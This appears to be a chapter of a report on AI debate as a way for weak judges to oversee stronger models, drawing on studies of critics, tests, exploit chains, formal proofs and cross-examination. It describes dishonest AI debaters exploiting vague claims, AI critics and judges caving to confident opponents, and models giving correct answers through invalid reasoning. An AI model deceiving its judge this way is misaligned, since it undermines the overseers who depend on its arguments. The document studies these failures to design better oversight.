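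Group discussion did not improve accuracy. People who read a debate were right 63.0 percent of the time before discussing it and 62.2 percent after. Discussion may still help people understand the evidence. Hans and her colleagues ran a mock trial about DNA in which jurors with less formal education understood the science better after deliberating.

Adding more copies of the same model to a panel of AI judges mostly did not help. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. Mixed panels did better. When seven judges drawn from several models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, though each verdict required all seven to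 read the debate and then discuss it for three rounds.

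## Failing tests, simulations and exploit chains as evidence

A challenger can prove that the drone's codebase is wrong without showing the judge any code. The challenger writes a test that places a simulated drone at 3,000 metres and reads the altitude in metres from the second module. The module should return 3,000 but returns 914. When the challenger quoted the code, the judge had to read three excerpts and work out how they fit together. With the test, the computer runs the modules together and the judge only has to compare two numbers. The judge's task would be no harder if the altitude passed through 50 modules before reaching the faulty one.

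The challenger does have to run the two modules together, since the second module passes its own tests.

Tests that a computer can run also make false claims about flaws easier to dismiss. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, explains that the maker of the Firefox browser had asked AI models to read risky code and report security problems, but too many of the reports were wrong. A plausible report takes little effort to generate but a lot of an engineer's time to answer. The results became useful when the models improved and Mozilla let them write and run test cases, so they could drop any suspected problem they couldn't reproduce.

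### What the judge still has to decide

A challenger could invent a result, or alter the program before testing it. The judge should therefore rerun the test on a trusted computer with an unaltered copy of the program. Like the software that verifies quotes, this shows that the evidence is genuine but doesn't settle what it means.

The judge also has to decide whether the test demands something the software is supposed to do. The drone's defender might say that the second module has always reported feet and that the test was wrong to expect metres. It is better to test what the whole drone does, which avoids this argument. If an operator orders the simulated drone to stay below 1,000 metres and it climbs to about 3,280 metres, the defender can't say that the test merely expected the wrong units.

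Tests that researchers rely on can be unfair. When Elasky and co-workers ran debates about BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the transcripts showed that some tests didn't match the written instructions, so the researchers had to build a corrected version.

To be convincing, a test must also use conditions that could occur in reality. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few permissions. To find out whether code could break out, Mozilla let AI models rewrite parts of Firefox, as long as the rewritten code ran only inside the sandbox. This is fair because an attacker who had taken over the sandbox could run any code there. Making the same change outside the sandbox would not show that an attacker could escape. In another test, a model altered Firefox's color picker to imitate a person choosing a color. That test is convincing only if a real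 person might make the same choice at the same moment.

With a plan, the judge usually has to rely on a simulation. Suppose a truck carries medicine to 30 villages in boxes that stay cold for 24 hours, and the last village is 840 kilometres into the trip. The defender simulates the trip at an average of 42 kilometres an hour, including stops, and the medicine reaches the last village after 20 hours. The challenger runs the same simulation at 30 kilometres an hour, and the medicine spoils four hours before the truck arrives. No single stage of the trip causes the problem, so a quotation from the plan would not have shown it.

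The simulation shows that the plan fails if the truck averages less than 35 kilometres an hour, but it doesn't show which speed is right. The debaters can now argue about that speed alone, and they can look up how long earlier deliveries took on the same roads. The judge must still worry about anything both debaters left out of the simulation, such as a bridge that floods in the rainy season.

### Debates about short programs

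Elasky's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether judges can use objections of this kind. One AI model, the proposer, answered a question and defended its answer. A copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole question and the whole answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. The consultancies used for comparison had no critic.

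The questions were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out the rule behind some colored grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, consultancy | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, debate |
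|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure for that pairing. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

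In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with debate, and judges did not reject noticeably more right answers. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the gains there.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one debate that worked and one that failed. In the successful one, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of *n* points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number *s*. The program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. A judge without a critic tried the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2*n* − 1 and gave the example of *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The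 minimum sum for three points is 5, so the request is impossible, but the program would accept it. The judge worked through the example and rejected the program.

In the second debate, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong answer when *n* was 0. The judge included *n* = 0 in a table of checks, but it relied on a special rule for that case that wasn't in the code. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence. Running the program would have shown the judge that it prints 4 for that input. When a judge can run the disputed program, it makes sense to require this before a verdict.

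Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first speech did as well as judges who read the full debate, including the rebuttals. In the successful pairings, the two gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This is probably because there is little left to argue about once the critic has supplied an input on which the program fails. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, which the researchers did not test.

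Each programming answer was a single short program that the judge could read in full. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can benefit from a good counterexample, but it doesn't show that a critic could find one in a codebase of a million lines. Elasky and colleagues propose to study long sessions by AI coding agents next, where an agent might make an edit that looks fine on its own but conflicts with something it did much earlier.

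### Attacks that combine several weaknesses

Companies already pay people to look for flaws that span a whole system. In a *penetration test*, the owner of a system authorizes testers to attack it within agreed limits and report how far they got. The testers play the challenger's part. They don't have to inspect every component, and they can combine any weaknesses they find. An *exploit chain* is a series of weaknesses in which each gives the access needed to use the next.

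Suppose a hospital's records are behind three layers of protection, and a reviewer finds a small weakness in each. The reviewer rates each weakness as minor because the other two layers would still keep an attacker out. That is reasonable if those layers hold, but an attacker who combines all three weaknesses may be able to reach every record. Reading the three reports side by side doesn't settle whether the combined attack would work, because the second weakness might require a permission that the first doesn't provide.

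A demonstration settles the dispute. The hospital puts a dummy record among the real ones, and the tester retrieves its contents. The defender can no longer say that another layer would have stopped the attack. The judge doesn't need to understand any of the three weaknesses, only to confirm that the tester stayed within the rules, for example by not using a password that the hospital had supplied for a different purpose.

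Firefox also has layered defenses. Mozilla says that one serious bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, and that attackers generally have to chain several together. But Mozilla doesn't require a demonstration of a complete chain before it rates a bug as serious. If a test triggers certain kinds of memory error, it gives the bug that rating and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found for a single release this way.

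This lower standard of proof probably makes Mozilla repair some bugs that no attacker could have used. But if a judge required a full chain, the defender would win whenever the challenger ran out of time after finding two of three links. A judge can instead require a complete chain as proof that the system is open to attack now, and accept a single link as proof that one layer needs repair.

Some of the Firefox bugs were themselves global flaws. One had been in the browser for 15 years and appeared only when unusual conditions coincided in distant parts of the code. An engineer reading any one of those parts would have had little reason to suspect the bug, but the model's test case triggered it on demand.

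### A contest between automated bug-finders

The AI Cyber Challenge tested automated searches of this kind on real codebases. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyze the final, in which seven teams' AI systems searched open-source software for about 143 hours with no human help. The organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of them modeled on past ones. In some projects the systems had to examine only a recent change, while in others they had to search the whole codebase. The largest program had 4.9 million lines.

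A team proved a vulnerability by submitting an input that made the software crash or otherwise misbehave. The inputs had to pass through entry points supplied by the organizers, so teams couldn't win by testing the software in ways nobody would use it. Five projects without these entry points did not count toward the score.

A proof earned one or two points and a working repair three to six, because a repair is more useful to programmers. Judging whether a written bug report was valid earned at most one point, partly because such judgments are more subjective. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score. The organizers also tested every repair against the inputs that all the teams had found, so teams in effect challenged each other's repairs, and a repair that stopped only its own team's attack could fail.

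According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43. They also found 18 that the organizers hadn't planted and wrote 11 repairs for those. Each task cost about $152 on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent of the planted vulnerabilities and repaired 25 percent.

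The planted vulnerabilities provide a known total against which to count what the systems missed. Nobody knows how many other flaws the software contained, so the share of real flaws such systems can catch can't be calculated from the 18 others they found. The totals also don't separate flaws confined to one function from flaws that involve several modules.

### How many demonstrated flaws get fixed

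The finalists kept searching after the contest, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives later results for one finalist, FuzzingBrain. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for open-source software that its Claude models have examined, and the figures below run to November 2, 2026.

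| Search | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 found, 43 confirmed by the software's maintainers | 36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 | 271 found | 271 |
| Claude models on 680 open-source projects | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 629 |

Mozilla's results were so good partly because it was searching its own software and had people ready to act on the findings. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Firefox releases in April 2026 fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't keep up with reports at that rate.

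Anthropic's count of fixes is disputed. VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the public ledger of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed. The firm had noticed a similar gap earlier in the year, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421 (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). On either count, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

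The search is part of Project Glasswing, which also gives companies access to Anthropic's models so they can examine their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix flaws in their own software without announcing them.

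Reports can be right even when few of the bugs get fixed. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings, reproduced the problems where they could, and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that this figure includes bugs that someone had already found and bugs the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review.

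Maintainers often accept that a flaw exists but disagree about how serious it is. In the sample that Garrity examined, Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. A program may crash in a test even though no outsider can reach the faulty part. In a debate, the challenger should therefore have to state what harm the demonstration shows, and the defender should be able to dispute it.

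The challenger may also want to prove that it found a flaw without telling attackers how to use it. Anthropic does this by publishing a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding and the test that demonstrates it, and revealing the details after the maintainers have had time to respond.

### Proving that nothing is wrong

A failing test proves that an artifact has a flaw, and a computer-checked proof can show that it has no flaws of a specified kind. Someone writes the claim and every step of its proof in a language such as Lean. A program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the judge doesn't need two debaters to argue about the steps.

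In October 2026, the company Axiom Math completed the largest proof of this type. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the proof, which establishes the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the human proof in about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

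Every step of the proof has to be correct, so the debate protocols that require arguments to tolerate errors would reject it. Lean doesn't need that tolerance because it checks every step.

The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were more significant. The most serious concerned a part called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a proof from 1986 depended on a false claim, to which the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom worked with the specialists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that fills the gap.

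A challenger who knew about PSL₂(49) could have refuted the 1986 argument by citing that group alone, but the classification theorem was true. In a debate decided by a single refuted claim, the judge would have to reject the argument without concluding that the theorem was false.

Before trusting a Lean proof, the judge must check that it proves the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a warning. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. The Lean version accidentally allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove this statement would quickly find the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than it looks is more dangerous, because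 it can have a valid proof.

The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. That is far fewer than 43.1 million, but still a lot to check, and Xena reports no known careful check of the definitions of the most irregular groups. The strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

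Sometimes the code doesn't address the main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 results came with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the principal theorem in its code is a less general result from later in the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, but a judge who saw only that the code passed the checker could easily have assumed it did.

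A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Lean's acceptance of the formal version therefore doesn't show that the paper's reasoning is correct, and debaters assessing the paper can still dispute that reasoning. The checker is also software and can have bugs, so Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) recommends developing independent checkers that can catch each other's mistakes.

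In software, a proof usually shows that a program meets its specification. The drone's defender could prove that on every possible flight, the second module reads the same altitude that the first one wrote. The proof would not show that the altitude sensor was accurate or that the specification included everything the drone needed to do. Few important claims about a novel or a clinic plan can be stated precisely enough for this kind of proof.

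### What a passed test leaves open

Without a proof, a defender may point out that everyone who attacked the artifact failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the attackers were. In the AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems missed nine of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or one in seven. Suppose a codebase is equally likely to contain one vulnerability of that kind or none. If a search of the same quality finds nothing, the chance of a vulnerability falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. That is a large improvement, but probably not enough for a drone or a hospital. The judge should be less reassured if the codebase might contain kinds of flaw that the search was not designed to find.

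Some flaws go undetected despite many attempts to find them. One of the bugs that AI models found in Firefox was 20 years old. Another, which involved an oversized table on a web page, had escaped years of *fuzzing*. Fuzzing means automatically running a program on enormous numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any cause a failure.

A failed attack is better evidence when the judge knows what the attacker tried. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with the templates that the browser uses to create objects. Mozilla responded by making these templates unchangeable instead of fixing each weakness separately. It later read the AI models' logs and saw that the models had tried this route many times and the new design had blocked them. The logs are evidence that Firefox resists this kind of attack, although they don't show that it is secure against others.

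A correct result can also come from bad reasoning. In trial debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. This happened even on recent olympiad problems, chosen because the models were unlikely to have memorized the answers. A test that checks only the answer would pass this work. In a research project, the reasoning may be what matters, because other people will build on it.

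Some defects don't make any test fail. Suppose the drone's programmers fix the mismatch by adding a separate conversion from metres to feet in 40 places. The drone now flies correctly and passes all its tests. But if the company later changes how the altitude is recorded, someone must find and update all 40 conversions, and missing one could bring the old error back. This makes the codebase hard to maintain, which the challenger can't demonstrate by running it because nothing has gone wrong yet.

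The challenger could ask for a different kind of trial, in which programmers who have never seen the code make a typical change to it and the judge is told how long they took and how many mistakes they introduced. If they did much better with a simpler version of the same software, that would be good evidence that the original is poorly organized. The debaters would first have to agree on what counts as a typical change, since the defender will prefer one that touches a single module and the challenger will prefer one that touches all 40 conversions.

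## Letting an opponent choose where to look, compared with dividing the work in advance

No failing test will reveal the 40 conversions scattered through the drone's code or the novel's two conflicting dates for the husband's death. Somebody has to read the code or the novel to find them, and the reading can be organized in three ways. Reviewers can divide it in advance, as in factored evaluation. Two debaters can both read everything, with the challenger choosing what to show the judge. Or a single AI model can read everything and give the verdict.

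### Two dates in 400 pages

Suppose the novel has 400 pages, ten to a chapter, and 20 reviewers each read a block of 20 pages. The funeral in chapter 3 is in the second block and the son's memory in chapter 31 is in the sixteenth, so no reviewer reads both, and all 20 approve. The reviewers would miss most other contradictions for the same reason, because two randomly chosen pages have only a 4.8 percent chance (19 in 399) of being in the same block.

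To be sure that somebody sees both pages, the reviewers can read every pair of blocks, which takes 190 reviews. A contradiction among three passages, like the one about the ages of Anna, Ben and Clara, may require reading every group of three blocks, which takes 1,140 reviews.

| Method | Reviews | Pages read in total | Time at a page a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each block by itself | 20 | 400 | 7 hours |
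| Every pair of blocks | 190 | 7,600 | 127 hours |
| Every group of three blocks | 1,140 | 68,400 | 1,140 hours |
| One reader for the whole novel | 1 | 400 | 7 hours |
| Two debaters and a judge | 1 debate | 800, plus the passages shown to the judge | 13 hours, plus the debate |

Longer blocks reduce the amount of reading. With *b* blocks, reviewing every pair means reading the novel *b* − 1 times, so reviewers who can handle 200 pages at once need only four blocks, six reviews and three readings. Shorter blocks also produce more false alarms. If each review has a 2 percent chance of reporting a contradiction that isn't there, 190 reviews of a consistent novel will produce almost four false alarms on average.

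Debate saves work here mostly because someone reads the whole novel, which a single reader can do without an opponent. The opponent matters more after someone has noticed the two dates, because the defender then has a reason to look for a chapter that explains them. A single reader can also cite the dates, but then nobody has the job of looking for an explanation.

### What separate verdicts cannot reveal

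Suppose the reviewers can only approve or reject their own blocks, and the novel passes if they all approve. The reviewer of chapter 3 has to approve a funeral in 1911, because the novel would be consistent if the son in chapter 31 also remembered the death as happening in 1911. The reviewer of chapter 31 has to approve a death in 1913, because the novel would be consistent if the funeral were also in 1913. When both chapters are in the same book, both reviewers still approve, however careful they are.

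The problem disappears if the reviewers report dates instead of verdicts. A coordinator who receives "1911" from one and "1913" from the other can see the contradiction. Dividing the text does no harm here, as long as the reviewers can pass on the right facts.

### The best case for dividing the work

Each of the 20 reviewers could list every dated event in their block and the people involved. The coordinator would sort the combined list by name and find two deaths for the same man. Between them, the reviewers would read the novel only once.

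*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes the same shortcut in tests of how well AI models read long texts, where many questions about pairs of entries need only one pass through the entries. The paper's own test, OOLONG-Pairs, prevents this by requiring a model to return every pair that meets some condition, so the work grows with the number of pairs. A challenger has an easier task because it needs to find only one contradictory pair.

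The coordinator also has to ask each reader the right question. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one reader has 3, 8 and 9, and another has 4, 6 and 7. If each reports the second-smallest number in their own part, the coordinator gets 8 and 6, but the right answer is 4. If each reports their two smallest numbers, the coordinator can find it.

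How much the readers have to tell each other depends on the task. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked this out for a simplified mathematical model of the transformer, the design behind most large language models:

- To look up a single fact, the reader who has it sends one message, however many readers there are.
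- To keep track of something that changes throughout the text, each reader sends a short report. In the novel about the twins, each reviewer would say whether Rose and Iris traded names an odd or even number of times in their block, and the coordinator would combine the 20 answers.
- To follow a chain in which each answer determines the next question, the number of messages grows with the number of links. If the drone's altitude passes through 50 modules, the coordinator may have to ask about 50 times where it goes next. Dividing the text saves no time on such a task.

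The flaw involving the twins suits divided reading because each reviewer needs to report only one bit. The clinic's budget is similar, since each reviewer can add up the prices in one part of the plan and the coordinator can add the subtotals. A debate can settle both by halving with commitments, but reviewers who divide the work don't need a defender to commit to anything.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that in their model a single reader can do any of this work with about the same total effort as the team. A team can still finish some tasks sooner, and it helps when the text is too long for one reader.

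All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what the reviewers should record. Reviewers who list dates won't notice that a character's eyes change from blue to brown, but someone who reads the whole novel might, without being told to look.

### Experiments on divided reading

In Ought's experiment with film reviews, one expert supported each claim, whether true or false, with subclaims and quotes, and another chose quotes to rebut each step. At least four people judged each step. Ought analyzed 49 of these arguments.

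People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the subclaims and quotes, the best method of combining the judgments accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 percent. But Ought chose that method after seeing the results, and three others had accuracies of 67, 59 and 55 percent.

Some of the mistakes had little to do with dividing the work. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was pleased that people would see its artistic treatment of history. The subclaims never supported the point about politics, but the second expert couldn't say this because rebuttals could contain only quotes. A debater could have said it in one sentence. In one setting, nine false claims passed, and for eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence.

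*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the idea to entire novels. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. It summarized short sections of a book, then summarized groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. When it summarized a later section, it also saw summaries of earlier ones. The people who trained the model compared each summary only with the text it condensed, so they didn't have to read the book. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per training example.

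Two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the summaries. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that people sometimes gave to human-written ones. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Summaries of whole books scored lower than those from individual steps, because mistakes accumulated from one step to the next.

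Some of these mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues thought that dividing the work might also have a more fundamental limit, because a novel can build up love or resentment through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. The final summary would then leave out a major theme, even though each chapter summary's omission was reasonable.

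Models can now read far more at once, and later experiments have compared the two approaches. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, had AI models rate 150 recent novels and compared the ratings with readers' averages on the website Goodreads. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the results were:

| How the model rated a novel | Correlation with readers' ratings (100 = same order) |
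|---|---|
| Read it all in one pass | 5.5 |
| Updated its rating after each chapter | 10.9 |
| Rated a summary of the novel | 13.4 |
| Rated each chapter and took the average | 15.2 |

Dividing the work helped, but all four methods did badly. A correlation of 15.2 means that the model preferred the novel readers rated higher in about 58 percent of pairs. Yang and Jin could test the one-pass method only on novels short enough for the model. A much smaller model that they trained on readers' reviews reached a correlation of 27.7 by rating summaries, so training made more difference than how they divided the work. The chapter ratings were not fully independent, because the model saw a summary of the plot so far when it rated each chapter.

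Xu and colleagues explain when dividing a text helps by distinguishing three sources of error: links between parts that are lost when the text is divided, confusion that grows with the length of the text, and mistakes in combining the results. They tested GPT-4o and other models from the same period on texts of 128,000 tokens. Dividing the text usually worked better than reading it all at once when the models had to find a number in a list, answer questions or write a summary. It worked badly when they had to infer the name of a character hidden in a script, because the clues were spread across many scenes.

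### One model reads everything

The leading models of 2025 still did worse on longer texts. *Oolong* (2025) tests whether a model can combine information from across a long text. When the text grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5's score fell from 86 to 46 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 91 to 62 percent.

Changing how a model reads the text can make up for some of this. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 on 199 questions of the same type, about texts of up to four million tokens. The model scored 59 percent when it received the whole text at once, 64 percent when it could split the text and run copies of itself on the parts, and 72 percent as a coding agent, which can write programs to work through the text. None of these methods used an opponent.

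A single reader is probably enough for the novel with two dates, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught every contradiction planted in stories of similar length, though it also raised many false alarms.

For research papers, the best results come from Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Their project used AI to write 1,000 papers about the effects of government policies, too many for people to check. To find out whether AI could check them, they drew up a list of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and measured how many planted errors various AI verifiers found. The first reasoning models found around 30 percent. About 18 months later, in February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent.

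That figure is for papers with one error each, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that verifiers catch a smaller share of the errors when a paper has several. They also measured false alarms with an earlier model, so it isn't clear how often Codex 5.6 Sol reports errors that don't exist. The verifiers' confidence was too unreliable to use for choosing which papers a person should check. CRED isn't claimed to include every type of error, and an overall score doesn't measure how well a verifier finds flaws that span a whole paper.

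Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model it tested in 2025 scored above about 21 percent. Models have improved so much since then that the two studies can't show how much of the difference comes from the type of error.

A verifier of this kind gives the judge a report that no opponent checks. If the judge can't tell a real error from a false alarm, 99 percent recall is not enough. The judge could let the paper's author respond to each reported error, which would turn the verifier into a challenger.

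### A reviewer and a critic

Adding a second AI model doesn't always improve a review. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a code change and another criticize the review. The two exchanged comments until they agreed or reached five rounds. Qiu and Gill tested this on 100 real pull requests, comparing the final comments with those of human reviewers. They measured the match with an F1 score, which is high only if most of the AI's comments match a human's and the AI finds most of the human comments.

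The pair scored 0.457, while a single reviewer scored 0.495. Two methods with several reviewers who didn't talk to each other scored about 0.50. Qiu and Gill describe two cases that show what went wrong:

- The reviewer found one real bug and added two or three vague worries. The critic agreed with all of them and added another. The AI judge that did the scoring considered three of the five final comments unfounded.
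- The reviewer approved a change that contained a real bug, and the critic objected. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The final review left out the bug, which one of the methods with separate reviewers had caught.

Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions. The critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted the review, or raise a concern without such code. The reviewer had to answer each concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted the suspected bug. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of any method they tested. They had found the problems on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on new pull requests. The score also counts a correct comment against the AI if no human reviewer made it.

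The procedure encouraged the critic to reach agreement, so it was not a debater. A challenger who would lose by conceding has a reason to keep objecting in the second case. But a challenger who wins if any charge succeeds also has a reason to add weak ones, which could make the first problem worse.

The critic was more useful when the cause of a bug was far from its effect. In a separate test, AI agents tried to fix bugs in real software. One bug was in a charting library, where clearing a chart made hidden labels reappear. Two other methods restored the settings that hid the labels after they had been deleted, and both fixes failed. The reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic noticed it, and the agent instead fixed the function in another file that was deleting the settings.

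Over 500 such tasks, adding the reviewer and critic raised the agent's success rate from 71.6 to 75.2 percent and increased token use to about 4.5 times as much. In one failure, the reviewer raised a speculative worry and the critic did not reject it. The agent then made unnecessary changes, and its repair failed the tests.

### What is impossible and what only costs more

If reviewers may only give verdicts on their own parts, debate can expose flaws that factored evaluation cannot, and no number of reviewers will find the two dates. Short notes written in advance remove some of these limits, but they don't help with details that nobody thought to record.

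This difference disappears if reviewers can examine any combination of parts, because some group of reviewers will eventually see all the passages a challenger would quote. For flaws that a few passages can show, the remaining difference is the amount of reviewing, which can be very large. A codebase with 1,000 modules has 499,500 pairs of modules and about 166 million groups of three. A challenger who suspects a mismatch of units can show the judge three excerpts without anyone having to review all those groups.

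But the challenger still has to find the mismatch. If reviewers know that units often cause problems, they can list the unit of every number in one pass and find the mismatch without a debate. Debate saves the most effort when nobody has anticipated the flaw but a challenger who reads across the whole work can recognize it. If the challenger overlooks it, reviewing every pair of passages would at least ensure that someone reads the relevant two together.

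None of these experiments compared all three methods on the same large artifact with known flaws, so it is unclear how much debate would save in practice. A challenger can also combine the methods by dividing its search among many copies of itself, changing the division when something looks suspicious, and bringing the judge only what it finds.

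## Questioning the author: cross-examination, oral defenses and design reviews

The drone's code doesn't specify the unit of the altitude. A challenger can work it out by tracing how each module uses the number, but it is quicker to ask the programmers to commit to a unit. If the programmer of the first module says metres and the programmer of the second says feet, the judge can see the flaw without reading any code.

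Questioning programmers about their codebase works best if they can't hear each other's answers. When a single AI debater defends the whole codebase, there is no one else to question, so Barnes and Christiano's team proposed questioning copies of the debater separately.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know what is in dispute

In their physics debates, Barnes and colleagues found that debaters could seldom define a concept precisely in the 250 characters they had. A dishonest debater could make a vague claim and later say it meant whatever was convenient. The judge couldn't simply rule against vague claims, because honest debaters made them too. Cross-examination works like this:

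1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it is at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent picks one of these statements and writes a question about it, of up to 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers at the same length. It has seen nothing that came after the statement, so it doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.
4. The opponent may ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to use.
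5. The opponent shows the judge the question and the answer in place of an argument.

One of their examples is about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and argues that three are up to 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime left. Without cross-examination, the debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that protects it. The saved copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which part the opponent will attack. In the example, it chooses to exclude 5, so the honest debater attacks the second count and wins.

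In the novel, the rule could test the defender's excuse that the son misremembers his father's death. The challenger asks one saved copy of the defender what year the father died, and another whether the son's memory in chapter 31 is accurate. If the first answers 1911 and the second answers yes, the defender probably made up the excuse after hearing the charge. This gives the judge a reason to distrust the defender, but it doesn't prove that the novel is flawed, since the author may still have intended the son's mistake.

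Letting the opponent choose among ten answers can also hurt an honest debater. If each copy gives a careless answer 5 percent of the time, the opponent has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the training game has no stable best strategy, because each debater does better when its own copies agree with one another but are unpredictable to the opponent, which may be a copy of the same model.

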